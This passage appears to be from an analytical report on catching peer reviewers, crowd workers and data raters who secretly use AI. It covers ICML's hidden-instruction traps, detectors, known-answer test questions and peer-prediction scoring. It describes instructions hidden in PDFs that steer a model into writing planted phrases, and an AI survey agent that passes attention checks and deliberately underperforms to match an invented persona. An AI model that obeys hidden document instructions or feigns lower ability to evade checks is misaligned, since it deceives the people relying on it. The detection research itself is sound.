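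Websites also keep parts of their methods secret, because cheats could use the details to avoid detection, so an innocent player cannot find an error in the calculation. FIDE's system has a similar weakness, since few players could repeat Regan's analysis, but they can read the threshold, the rules and the reasons for a decision. A company that hires evaluators has much the same freedom as Chess.com, because it can usually stop giving a contractor work without publishing a standard of proof or offering an appeal.

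## What is known about evaluators who secretly use AI

The strongest evidence that evaluators secretly use AI comes from scientific peer review. In 2026, the organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) caught 506 reviewers using AI after they had agreed not to. The evidence about data raters is much weaker and consists mostly of press reports and studies of other online work.

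### The hidden phrases at ICML

ICML's reviewers worked under one of two policies. The conservative policy banned language models at every stage of review. The permissive policy let reviewers use a model to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses or draft the review. The organisers report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) that everyone under the conservative policy had requested it or said they would accept either one.

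To enforce the ban, the organisers hid an instruction in the PDF of each paper, where a language model would read it but a person would not see it. The instruction was to include in the review two phrases, which the organisers had drawn at random for each paper from a dictionary of 170,000. In trials shortly before the submission deadline, the instruction worked in more than 80% of attempts with most models. Software searched the submitted reviews for the phrases, and a person read every flagged review to make sure the reviewer wasn't simply pointing out the hidden text.

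*Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for detecting AI-written reviews, which is to hide an instruction in the paper under review that tells a model to include a marker in its review. The most reliable marker tested was an invented citation, which models included in 98.6% of reviews when the instruction was in white text. Over 94% of marked reviews kept their marker after a second model paraphrased them.

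An honest reviewer could still use the chosen phrases by coincidence, but the organisers can calculate how likely that is. Suppose an honest review happens to contain m phrases from the dictionary. Because the organisers chose their two phrases at random, the chance that both are among those m is

m(m − 1) / (170,000 × 169,999)

An honest review containing eight dictionary phrases (m = 8) has about a 1 in 516 million chance of being falsely flagged. Reviewers under the ban wrote roughly 53,000 reviews. If every one were honest and contained eight such phrases, the chance of even one false flag would be about 1 in 10,000. The organisers also calculated a chance of 0.0001 for the real reviews.

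The organisers flagged 795 reviews by 506 people. Of these people, 398 were reviewing in return for submitting their own papers, and the organisers rejected 497 of those papers, about 2% of all submissions. They deleted the flagged reviews. They also deleted every review by the 51 reviewers who had used AI in more than half of their reviews, and removed those reviewers from the pool. Some of those caught wrote to the organisers to admit the violation.

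Reviewers under the ban wrote about five reviews each, so those 51 are surprisingly few. If a reviewer pasted a model's output into all five reviews, and the marker worked 80% of the time, there would be a 94% chance that at least three contained the phrases. Most of the other 455 therefore probably used AI for only some of their reviews, or rewrote its output enough to remove the phrases.

### Why 1% is a floor

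The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews at the conference and 1.5% of those under the ban. Agarwal and colleagues say the method may catch only the most careless users, who upload the PDF and paste the answer into the review. It misses reviewers who ask a model for criticisms and then write them up in their own words, because their reviews don't contain the phrase. The trap was also easy to avoid for anyone who knew about it, and it was public knowledge for almost the whole review period.

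Kim, Deng and colleagues measured AI use at the same conference in two other ways in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026). They surveyed reviewers anonymously and ran 1,000 reviews through Pangram, a commercial detector that labels text as human, AI or mixed. The conference had randomly assigned the writers of those reviews to one policy or the other.

| Measure | AI banned | Limited AI use allowed |
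|---|---|---|
| Reviews containing both hidden phrases | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Reviewers who said they had used a language model | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Reviews that Pangram rated as AI or mixed | 51.8% | 64.6% |

The hidden phrases catch little of the AI use, as the right-hand column shows. More than nine in ten reviewers under the permissive policy said they had used a model, but only 2.9% of the reviews contained the phrases. Much of that use was polishing or background reading, which would not normally put the phrases into a review.

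None of the three figures for the ban is a good estimate of prevalence. The survey reached only about 7% of reviewers and excluded those the organisers had caught. Award-winning reviewers were overrepresented, although correcting for this only raised the 22.5% to 23.3%. Rule-breakers also had a reason not to answer. Pangram's figure may be too high, since its "mixed" label can cover a review that a person wrote and a model tidied up. The true share is probably well above 1.5%, but the data don't narrow it down much further.

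Under the permissive policy, 36.5% of reviewers admitted to using AI in at least one way that the rules explicitly disallowed. About 15% had asked a model to identify a paper's strengths or weaknesses, and 16% had used one to draft an outline or part of the review. These reviewers had handed a model some of the judgement that the conference wanted from them. When asked why, reviewers mentioned heavy workloads, lack of time and uncertainty about what was allowed.

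A hidden phrase in a review shows that a model read the paper and that some of the model's output reached the review, but it gives no evidence about whether the reviewer could have assessed the paper alone. Agarwal and colleagues say they were not judging the quality of the flagged reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

### Planted evidence and chess statistics

Regan's chess model predicts how an honest player would play, so an out-of-date rating can lead to a false accusation. ICML's organisers chose the phrases at random, so their calculation does not depend on how reviewers normally write.

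Rao and colleagues chose the phrases at random because a detector based on writing style can repeatedly flag the same innocent person. If a reviewer has always favoured a phrase that is also common in text from language models, every review they write will look suspicious. With random phrases, that reviewer is no more likely to be flagged on the next paper than anyone else with an equally varied vocabulary.

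ICML's test was also stricter than FIDE's. FIDE's threshold of 5.00 would give about a 1.5% chance of at least one false flag among 53,000 honest reviews, roughly 150 times the chance under ICML's test. Because ICML's test should produce so few false flags, the base rate of AI use hardly affects how far the organisers can trust the 795 flags they found.

The method depends on controlling the document the evaluator receives. A chess tournament organiser can't use a similar method, because a chess engine processes only the position on the board and can't follow a hidden instruction. Evaluators can also get around the method by retyping the text or using a model that ignores instructions in documents. Several respondents to Kim, Deng and colleagues' survey praised the method but called it "already obsolete" for such reasons.

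### Objections at NeurIPS

Later in 2026, another large machine-learning conference, NeurIPS, also hid instructions in papers. In its handbook, NeurIPS (2026) told reviewers not to share anything about submissions with "unsanctioned LLMs", because the papers were confidential. Reviewers could still use chatbots for background research.

Some reviewers found the hidden instructions and objected publicly, as The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) describes. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, argued that a trap which "presumes bad faith" damages the relationship that reviewing depends on. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, called the trap a "poor mechanism" that would not solve peer review's larger problems, and thought reviewers were getting too much of the blame.

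Auer's experience also shows how the trap can harm an innocent author. He sometimes converts PDFs to Word documents, which made some of the hidden text visible. He assumed that the authors had planted it to manipulate reviewers, and rejected the paper. He withdrew the rejection only after he found hidden text in a second paper and saw other researchers discussing it online. His suspicion was reasonable, because some authors have hidden instructions in their papers to get favourable reviews, and the NeurIPS handbook forbids this. He worried that other reviewers had rejected papers for the same reason without discovering their mistake.

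The NeurIPS committee told The Transmitter that it couldn't discuss the hidden instructions in detail without making them less effective. It said it was replying to every reviewer who noticed them to say that the paper should not be penalised, but this protects an author only if the reviewer asks. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML and shared its method with NeurIPS, defended the instructions as workable and said that researchers at ICML had shown "overwhelming support" for them.

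The loss of trust matters, though ICML reduced it by letting reviewers state which policy they wanted. A conference could also warn authors and reviewers that its papers contain hidden text. Such a warning would have spared Auer's first author, but it would help dishonest reviewers avoid the trap.

Honest reviewers might easily write some of the phrases NeurIPS used, such as "This work addresses the central challenge" and "The claims of the paper". Atito found the same prompt in all four papers she was reviewing and in her own. If NeurIPS used the same few phrases in every paper, ICML's calculation would not apply, and the organisers would need to know how often honest reviewers use those phrases. NeurIPS has not explained how it chose them.

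### Crowd workers in 2023

The first measurements of secret AI use came from crowd workers, who do small online tasks for a few dollars or less. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid 44 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk a dollar for each medical abstract they summarised (*Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). They trained a classifier on summaries written by people for an earlier study and summaries written by ChatGPT. It labelled 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) as AI-written, or 15 (33%) at a stricter threshold. With so few summaries, the margins of error were wide, from 20% to 45% even for the stricter figure.

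Researchers checked a classifier that labels summaries as human-written or AI-written against a record of the workers' keystrokes. Five summaries contained no pasted text, and the classifier had labelled all five as human-written. When a worker had pasted text that mostly didn't come from the original abstract, the classifier usually labelled the summary as AI-written.

*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up the next month, used the same task on another platform, Prolific. About a third of workers given no instructions about AI appeared to use it. The researchers then divided 720 people among nine versions of the task to see what would discourage AI use. Without any restrictions, estimated use was 27.6%. A direct request not to use AI reduced it only to 24.0%. When the researchers also showed the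 abstract as an image, so that workers could not copy the text, it fell to 15.9%. Disabling copy and paste instead had almost the same effect.

Workers often denied using AI. The strictest checks caught 31 people, for example because they had finished impossibly fast or pasted in part of ChatGPT's web page, but only 11 admitted it. Surveys may therefore undercount AI use, though ICML's reviewers had less reason to lie because their survey was anonymous. Blocking pasting also meant that researchers could no longer use it as a clue.

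These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The workers were not experts, they were writing rather than evaluating, and the chatbots of 2023 were far weaker and less widespread than today's. Summarising was also unusually easy to hand to a chatbot. But *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, the journal version of the follow-up, warns that workers would probably soon also use AI for multiple-choice questions and image labelling, if they weren't already.

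### Expert data raters

Nobody has published a comparable measurement for the experts who grade AI outputs for a living. Besides the dismissals that Cox described, there is a statement from Mercor. A spokeswoman said that the company had caught some contractors using AI to rate the outputs of AI models, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in *Tech Startup Hiring Desperate Unemployed People to Teach AI* (Tangermann, 2026). The statement is valuable because it comes from the employer and concerns this kind of evaluation. But Mercor hired tens of thousands of contractors in 2025, so "some" could mean a handful or several thousand.

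She also said contractors must install time-tracking software so the company can see whether they are cutting corners. The software might expose someone who grades a long medical answer in four seconds, but it would do little to catch someone who waits a few minutes before submitting a chatbot's verdict or who uses a chatbot on a phone.

Surveys of other workers suggest that the practice may be common. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of 48,340 people by Gillespie and colleagues, in which roughly half of employees reported using AI in ways that broke their employer's rules. Over half had hidden their use of AI and presented its output as their own. Most of these people were not evaluators, so the figures don't show how common the practice is among data raters, but they make it hard to assume that a ban in a contract is enough.

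Among groups whose secret AI use has been measured, ICML's reviewers are probably the closest to expert raters. Both have specialist knowledge and make judgements that others rely on. But their incentives differ, because a contractor paid by the task earns more by working faster, while ICML reviewers who used AI mostly saved time on unpaid work and risked having their own papers rejected.

### What text detectors can do

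An employer can run evaluators' written explanations through an AI-text detector. The best detectors have improved greatly since 2023. Saha, Juneja and colleagues tested five of them on 50,156 peer reviews in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026). The human-written reviews dated from 2017 or earlier, before anyone could have used a chatbot. The table shows how often the two commercial detectors labelled a review as AI-written.

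| Type of review | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Written entirely by AI | 98.3% | 95.8% |
| Written by a person | 0% | 1% |
| Written by a person, polished by AI | 3.1% | 3.4% |

The figures for human reviews may overstate the detectors' accuracy, because the developers could have trained them on the same public collection. But other tests also found few false positives. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram flagged only 2 of 20,100 web pages in a human-written control sample, although it caught only 71% of AI text in languages other than English. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports false-positive rates near zero when leading language models acted as detectors on 9,687 human documents. Free detectors are much weaker. The best one Saha and colleagues tested caught only 70% of fully AI-written reviews.

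Employers can set a limit on false accusations before they choose a detector. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), an audit of three commercial detectors and a free one, proposes such a "policy cap". Chicago Booth gives the example of flagging at most 0.5% of human-written texts, and reports that only Pangram consistently performed well enough for this kind of use. The auditors recommend repeating the tests regularly, since users can run AI text through "humanizer" programs that rewrite it to evade detection.

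The detectors have most trouble with text that a person wrote and an AI edited. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested research abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the originals, but after light AI editing Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. Saha and colleagues found a rate of only 3%, probably because their editing differed and they did not count "mixed" labels as accusations. A flag on an AI-edited review would be correct under ICML's ban, which covered polishing, but would be a false accusation under the permissive policy, which allowed it.

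Even a 3% error rate would produce 2,250 false accusations among 75,000 reviews that AI had only polished. Pangram's developer claims that AI wrote 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, another machine-learning conference, but Saha and colleagues think this widely repeated figure probably includes reviews in which AI did only part of the work. ICLR used detectors only to decide which reviews its senior members should examine for false claims or invented references.

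People who write in a second language are at higher risk of being falsely accused of using AI. A 2023 study by Liang and colleagues found that several popular detectors of the time were biased against non-native English speakers, whose word choices are often more predictable. *Style as a Confound* (2026) re-examines the problem using 13 publicly available detectors, not including Pangram or GPTZero. Non-native speakers also have more reason to ask an AI to correct their English, which produces the kind of text that commercial detectors misjudge. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) describes similar worries about autistic writers, but the evidence so far is mostly anecdotal.

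### Scores and choices

Text detectors cannot analyze a bare score or label, and even a brief comment may be too short for them. Most detector developers recommend a minimum length, and Turnitin suggests 300 words for its detector.

The ICML experiment suggests that organisers can learn little about reviewers' AI use from scores alone. Kim, Deng and colleagues compared the two randomly assigned groups on 940 papers that had reviewers from both. The share of reviews that Pangram rated as AI or mixed was 13 percentage points higher under the permissive policy, but the average scores differed by only 0.002 on a six-point scale. Much of the extra AI use was probably polishing, which shouldn't affect scores anyway.

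Employers could require raters to explain each verdict in writing, then check the explanations with an AI-text detector. The detector would miss a dishonest rater who took the verdict from a chatbot but wrote the explanation without help, and it would flag an honest rater who reached the verdict alone but asked a chatbot to write it up.

Hidden instructions could in principle reveal AI use in choices too. Suppose a company hides an instruction in each of 50 yes-or-no questions, telling any AI that reads it to give an answer chosen by coin flip. An honest evaluator will match the coin on about 25 questions, with a standard deviation of about 3.5, whatever their skill. If an evaluator forwards every question to an AI that obeys 80% of the time, the expected number of matches is 45, which is 5.7 standard deviations above the honest average.

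This would keep the main advantage of ICML's method, since the company would not need to know how honest evaluators normally answer. But a model might refuse to falsify a verdict more often than it refuses to include a harmless phrase, and an attentive evaluator might notice that the chatbot's answers were absurd. The test would also be poor at detecting occasional use. Someone who forwarded one question in ten would match the coin on about 27 of the 50, well within the range expected by chance.

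## Testing evaluators with questions whose answers are known

An employer can test whether an evaluator can do the work, and not just whether they used AI, by asking questions whose answers it already knows. The Amsterdam Chess Test, one of the data sets in *A Latent Space Accumulator Model for Response Time* (2022), tests chess players this way, giving them 30 seconds to find the best move in each of 40 positions. Chess players also have ratings, which evaluators lack, and a good set of questions could give evaluators something similar.

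### A rating built from questions

Testing organisations rate people with item response theory. Frederic Lord developed it in a 1951 dissertation at Princeton, and his work has influenced the scoring of the SAT and many other standardized tests, according to *Sliding-Scale Problems* (2018). The simplest version, the Rasch model, places each person's skill, θ, and each question's difficulty, b, on the same scale. The chance of a right answer is

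P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

A person whose skill equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance. One unit more skill raises the chance to 73%, and two units raise it to 88%. (Yes-or-no questions need an adjusted formula, because someone with no skill at all still gets half of them right by guessing.)

This is the Elo formula in different units. Sigfrid, Fackle-Fornius and Miller (2024), in *Estimating abilities with an Elo-informed growth model*, convert one formula into the other by rescaling the ratings and treating the question as the opponent, so that a right answer counts as a win. One unit of skill is 400/ln 10, or about 174 Elo points. The formulas match partly by historical accident. Elo originally used the normal curve, and the logistic curve came later as an approximation that was easier to compute (*Score-Driven Rating System for Sports*, 2026).

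An employer can also update the rating after each answer, as in chess:

new θ = old θ + K(y − P)

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and K sets the size of the step. With K = 0.4, an evaluator who had a 73% chance of answering correctly gains about 0.11 for a right answer and loses about 0.29 for a wrong one.

Regan's chess model treats positions as the Rasch model treats test questions. Regan and Biswas's *Psychometric Modeling of Decision Making Via Game Play* describes it as an extension of Rasch modelling to questions with several possible answers. Matching the engine's first choice is like answering correctly on a multiple-choice test, and playing a move that loses value is like losing points on an exam that gives partial credit.

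A tester who uses the Rasch model usually learns how hard a question is by giving it to a large group of people. Regan's model instead calculates difficulty from the engine's values for the available moves, so it works even for a position that nobody has faced. Medical grading has no such engine, so an employer has to try the questions on a large group of people who answer without AI.

With reliable difficulties, an employer could calculate an expected score just as Regan does. Suppose an evaluator's rating is two units above 20 of the questions on a test, one unit above another 20 and level with the last 10. The expected score is

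20 × 0.88 + 20 × 0.73 + 10 × 0.50 ≈ 37.2

The formula used for chess moves gives a standard deviation of about 2.9. If this evaluator scored 47, the z-score would be 3.3, which would be a reason to look more closely. The calculation depends on an earlier rating that the evaluator earned without help.

It also depends on honest answers from the group that set the difficulties. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) points out that only differences between Elo ratings are meaningful, so the ratings don't show an improvement that every player shares equally. Suppose the members of the group would each get a question right 65% of the time alone, but all use an AI and get it right 95% of the time. The question then looks about 2.3 units easier than it is, and an honest newcomer with the same unaided skill would look 400 Elo points weaker than the group.

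### A certificate with 50 questions

Suppose a company certifies anyone who answers at least 40 of 50 questions correctly. To keep the arithmetic simple, the questions are equally hard, so a candidate has the same chance, p, of getting each one right. The probability of passing is

P(pass) = Σ C(50, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(50 − k), for k from 40 to 50

where C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions from 50. The table also shows what happens if the company raises the pass mark to 46.

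| Candidate | Expected score | Chance of passing at 40 | Chance of passing at 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 65% of the time | 32.5 | 1.6% | 0.001% |
| Right 90% of the time | 45 | 99.1% | 43% |
| Forwards every question to an AI that is right 95% of the time | 47.5 | 99.997% | 90% |

Among honest candidates, someone who is right 90% of the time is about 62 times as likely to pass as someone who is right 65% of the time, so a pass is strong evidence of skill.

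The result in the last row applies to a candidate of any skill, because the candidate's own accuracy does not enter the calculation. If 30% of the weaker candidates forward everything, about 31% of the weaker group will pass. A skilled candidate is then only about three times as likely to pass as a weaker one. Forwarding only some of the questions also helps a great deal. A candidate who is right 65% of the time and forwards a random half of the questions has about a 58% chance of getting a certificate.

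A company that suspects this would make things worse by raising the pass mark. At 46, most of the honest experts fail, but nine in ten of the people who forward everything still pass. When nobody supervises the candidates, the test mainly measures whether they have access to a good AI. *Generative AI and the changing meaning of survey responses* (Aung, 2026) describes the same problem in online surveys of health knowledge, which depend on the assumption that the answers reflect what respondents themselves know. The company could supervise the test, but a certificate would still not show how the evaluator works afterwards.

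### Hidden questions in daily work

Rating platforms therefore mix questions with known answers into the ordinary work. *Test Question Best Practices*, a guide by the data-labelling company Appen for its customers, recommends 50 to 100 of these test questions for each job. Workers answer some in a quiz before they start and the rest during the job, and the platform automatically removes anyone whose accuracy on them falls below the customer's threshold. The test questions must look exactly like the other items, because workers who could spot them would answer only those carefully.

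*How Do You Grade the Graders?*, a post from the health-AI company Qure.ai, describes a small version of this method. Annotators work through batches of 30 audio recordings, three of which are hidden test items. The company has too few annotators to find mistakes by comparing their answers, because an error they all share would go unnoticed. But three items are weak evidence of the quality of one batch. An annotator who is right 65% of the time gets all three right in 27% of batches, and one who is right 90% of the time still gets at least one wrong in 27% of batches.

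The oldest large-scale use of the idea is probably in airport security. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing software that inserts fictional images of guns and other threats into X-ray images of passengers' bags. The method, called threat image projection, is now common. When a screener presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately reveals whether it was fictional. The system also records every fictional threat the screener misses.

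Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, examined four years of these records from a European airport, covering 728 screeners and about 1.2 million projected threats. They wanted to know how many images it takes to measure one person. Their yardstick was reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people and not from chance. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability

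kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Testing experts recommend a reliability of at least 0.7 for a first impression, at least 0.8 for decisions about individuals, and ideally more than 0.9. In the first half-year, reaching 0.7 took 93 images per screener and reaching 0.9 took 357. By the last half-year, it took 189 and 728, and no screener had seen as many as 728. Qure.ai's annotators do at most two batches a day, containing six test items in total. If they differed from one another as much as the screeners did in the first half-year, reaching 0.9 would take about 60 working days.

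The numbers rose because the screeners' scores rose. As more screeners found nearly all the threats, it became harder to tell them apart by score. Buser and colleagues could not determine how much of the rise in scores was real improvement and how much was familiarity with old images. Evaluators who forwarded their work to the same chatbot would also be hard to tell apart, because they would all get roughly the chatbot's score.

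The airport could also check its scores against more realistic tests, in which its auditors regularly tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of the items in nearly 1,200 tests. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on the projected images had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item. Few employers of AI evaluators seem to have a comparable way to check their scores.

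Hidden questions measure how accurate the work is, and they catch people who click at random. At an airport, they also measure the screener's own skill, because the screener works beside the X-ray machine and has little chance to consult anyone. An evaluator working at home can forward the hidden questions to an AI along with all the others. In the example above, that evaluator would average 95% and look better than an honest expert at 90%. A platform that automatically removes its least accurate workers could therefore remove honest people and keep those who use AI.

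The theory behind such checks has the same gap. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) models people who choose the better of two AI answers and a company that pays them a bonus for doing well on hidden questions. In one version of the model, an annotator either judges a pair properly or picks at random, and the company estimates how often each happens. Adding questions improves the estimate more slowly than in an ordinary statistical test, because annotators adjust their effort to the bonus. In an experiment on the platform Prolific, the hidden questions revealed annotators' behaviour better than standard attention checks did. But someone who copies from a good chatbot does not pick at random, so the model would classify them as fully committed.

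### An AI that passes attention checks

Attention checks are a simpler kind of known-answer question, asking for something any attentive person can do, such as choosing a particular option or recalling a detail from a short text. Researchers still use them to screen the human data they compare AI against. For a test of business decisions in *GAIN*, Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami (2026) inserted dummy scenarios that told participants which answer to select, and excluded anyone who selected a different one.

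Westwood built an AI respondent to test whether attention checks would stop it, as reported in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025). The program ran on OpenAI's o4-mini, with a prompt of about 500 words and an invented identity for each survey. It answered each of 20 attention checks from the research literature 300 times and made ten errors in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%.

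Westwood also tried the opposite check, using tasks that are easy for an AI but nearly impossible for a person, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly. A respondent who succeeds is probably a machine. The program declined 97.7% of these tasks, as a person would. It also adjusted how much it appeared to know to fit its invented identity. It named 95.5% of US state capitals correctly when posing as someone with a postgraduate degree, but only 30% when posing as someone who had not finished high school. An evaluator could presumably ask a chatbot to hold back in the same way, and submit work that is good but not good enough to raise suspicion.

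The attention checks failed because they depended on reading and simple reasoning, which language models now do at least as well as most people. Westwood warns that harder tasks that people can still do and machines can't would also exclude real people, particularly those with less education or a different first language. Testers are even less likely to find suitable tasks for evaluators, because an evaluator's job is to read and judge text.

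More recent evidence is less bleak. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) tried 12 tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person under observation. Some tests flagged nobody, and others flagged too many humans. Five worked well, and together they flagged every AI agent that had only basic instructions for avoiding detection, along with 2.4% of the people. On seven survey platforms, these five tests flagged between 6% and 41% of respondents.

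None of the five tests relied on a task that is too hard for AI. Some checked for unnatural typing, for example, or hid instructions in transparent text, much as ICML did. One was a task designed to expose superhuman ability, an approach that evidently can still work in the right form. But an expert with full knowledge of the tests built an agent that escaped detection. Running it cost $6.23 per survey, far more than the $1 participants earned, but a specialist with a well-paid grading job could easily afford that.

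Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that passing isolated checks is much easier than staying on a platform that verifies identities and follows its members over time. (The journal rejected their reply. One of them works for Prolific and another has advised it.) They also want researchers to distinguish programs that act alone from people who use AI to help with their answers. Both points are fair, but they do little to help an employer of evaluators. The physician who forwards answers to a chatbot would pass every identity check, because he or she is a real person with a valid licence and a normal work history. Zhang and colleagues accept that their own tests may miss people who use AI only to improve their answers.

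### Wrong keys, leaks and disagreement

These calculations all assume the answer key is right. Suppose the 50-question test now has only yes-or-no questions, and the key is wrong on five of them. An expert who is right 90% of the time will usually be marked wrong on those five, and the expert's chance of reaching the pass mark of 40 falls from 99% to 77%. Someone who forwards everything to the AI that is right 95% of the time still passes 98% of the time. If the company had used the same AI to write the key, the forwarder would get full marks, even on questions where the key is wrong.

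Complaints from workers can expose such errors. If too many workers miss and contest the test questions, Appen's platform pauses the job so that the customer can review them. This works only if workers see the answers, which also makes it easier for them to share the answers with others. Appen therefore lets customers hide both the answers and the fact that an item was a test, but then workers can't contest the answers or learn from them.

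Leaks are a serious risk when the question pool is small, and *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes that workers flag questions that recur. If a company draws each 50-question test at random from a pool of 100, two people who have taken it will together have seen about 75 of the questions. If they share the answers with a friend who is right 65% of the time, the friend's expected score rises from 32.5 to about 46, with no AI involved.

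In expert work, a candidate can also disagree with the answer key without being wrong. The two physicians who graded the Japanese test JHealthBench-L agreed on 75.6% of items. If one of them had written the key to a 50-question test of similar items, the other would score about 38 on average and have a 29% chance of passing.

Appen suggests accepting several answers when a question is partly a matter of opinion. Liu and colleagues recommend questions whose answers are highly certain, and they use a reward model, an AI that predicts which answer people will prefer, to help select them. Either approach makes the test fairer to honest experts but easier for a chatbot. If one AI is confident about a question, other AIs are likely to get it right. Removing every question that experts dispute also leaves the cases that least need an expert.

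An employer can be more certain of the answer key if it plants the errors itself. For example, it can take a medical answer that several specialists have approved, change a dose, and check whether the evaluator notices. The weakness, as with threat image projection, is that planted errors may not look like natural ones. Screeners in an earlier study considered about a third of the projected images unrealistic, and Buser and colleagues found that real threats were harder to detect than projected ones.

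Testers can also plant only errors that someone has already thought of. Oversight matters most when a model fails in a way that nobody has noticed, or gives an answer that no available expert can confirm, and a tester can't write an answer key for those cases. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, deal with a similar problem by testing for consistency. They describe a moral problem to a language model, describe it again with irrelevant details added, and compare the considerations that the model lists each time. An employer could give evaluators similar pairs of cases without knowing the right answer to either. But the eight models in the study were largely consistent, so an evaluator who forwarded both cases to a chatbot would probably pass. To score evaluators without an answer key, an employer has to compare their judgements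 with those of other people and of the AI they might be copying.

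## Measuring what an evaluator adds beyond an AI

For about twenty years, economists and computer scientists have studied how to score people's answers without an answer key, mostly to get honest product reviews and fair grades from fellow students. Their method, peer prediction, scores people by how much their answers help predict other people's. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026), which uses the method to evaluate and train language models, explains why this rewards knowledge. Someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, but someone who can't solve it is little help in predicting the answers of those who can.

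### Scoring answers without an answer key

The simplest scheme would pay people for giving the same answer as someone else. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, show how this encourages dishonesty. In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. Buyers have a good experience 85% of the time with a good product and 45% of the time with a bad one. A buyer who has a bad experience should still think there is a 54% chance that the next buyer will have a good one. If the website pays for matching reports, this buyer will falsely report a good experience.

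Miller and colleagues treat each report as a forecast instead. A good report raises the predicted chance of the next buyer being satisfied from 65% to 71%, and a bad report lowers it to 54%. The website pays each buyer according to how well the forecast fits the next report, using a formula that gives the highest average payment to an accurate forecast. The dissatisfied buyer now does best by telling the truth, if the others do too. However, the website has to know all these probabilities, and the buyers have to share its beliefs about them. Qiu and colleagues consider the need for shared beliefs the biggest barrier to using peer prediction in practice.

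*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) describes a method, correlated agreement, that needs much less information because it compares people over several questions. It extends an earlier method by Dasgupta and Ghosh. With yes-or-no questions, it adds a point when two people agree on the same question and subtracts a point when one person's answer matches the other's answer to a different question. The subtraction removes agreement that comes only from habit.

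Suppose that 5% of the comments on a website are toxic and that honest moderators label 90% of comments correctly. Two honest moderators agree on 82% of comments. A lazy moderator who labels everything "not toxic" agrees with an honest one on 86%, and so would earn more if moderators were rewarded only for matching labels. But two honest moderators' labels for different comments match only 76% of the time, while the lazy moderator's still match an honest one's 86% of the time. If we subtract the match rate on different comments from the match rate on the same comments, the honest pair scores 0.82 − 0.76 = 0.06 and the lazy moderator scores 0.86 − 0.86 = 0.

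### A shortcut that everyone shares

Correlated agreement fails if people can agree by using a shortcut that gives different answers to different questions. A student grading an essay can glance at its length or grammar, and other students will see the same thing. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) proves that a scoring rule that uses only the graders' reports, with no prior information about how those reports are related, cannot guarantee that honest grading earns the highest reward. Such a rule cannot identify which of several shared clues the teacher cares about.

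*Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) gives an example in which scoring graders by their agreement with each other favors those who ignore quality. Graders who judge an essay's quality are right 70% of the time, those who check only the writing style are right about the style 90% of the time, and those who check only the length are always right about the length. Two graders who use the same approach therefore agree on 58%, 82% or 100% of essays, respectively. Half the essays are good, half are well written and half are long, so chance agreement is 50% in each case. The correlated agreement score, which subtracts chance agreement from actual agreement, is 0.08 for judging quality, 0.32 for checking style and 0.50 for checking length.

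Paying for agreement can also discourage an expert from giving the right answer when they expect everyone else to be wrong. Kong and Schoenebeck give the example of asking which US state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, so someone who knows the answer is Maine may say Florida anyway.

A chatbot is an even better shortcut than an essay's length. It takes seconds to use, gives much the same answer to everyone, and is usually right. If half of a set of medical answers are correct, two evaluators who copy their verdicts from the same chatbot agree on every answer and score 0.50, while two honest physicians who are each right 90% of the time score only 0.32.

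### The conditioned agreement score

In their 2025 paper on crowdsourced labels, Zhang and colleagues adapt correlated agreement so that it gives no credit for agreement that an AI's answers would explain. The tester puts the same questions to an AI and records its answers, called Z. The rest of the procedure has four steps:

1. Sort the questions into groups according to the AI's answer, so that all the questions to which it said "yes" are in one group.
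2. For each question an evaluator answered, pick another evaluator who answered it, and add a point if the two agree.
3. Pick a different question from the same group that the second evaluator also answered. Subtract a point if the second evaluator's answer to it matches the first evaluator's answer to the original question.
4. Average the points within each group, then combine the groups in proportion to their size.

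Suppose that an AI and two honest physicians each judge 90% of medical answers correctly, that their errors are unrelated, and that half the answers are correct. The table shows the physicians' verdicts on 100 answers that the AI marked as correct.

| | Second physician: correct | Second physician: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **First physician: correct** | 73 | 9 |
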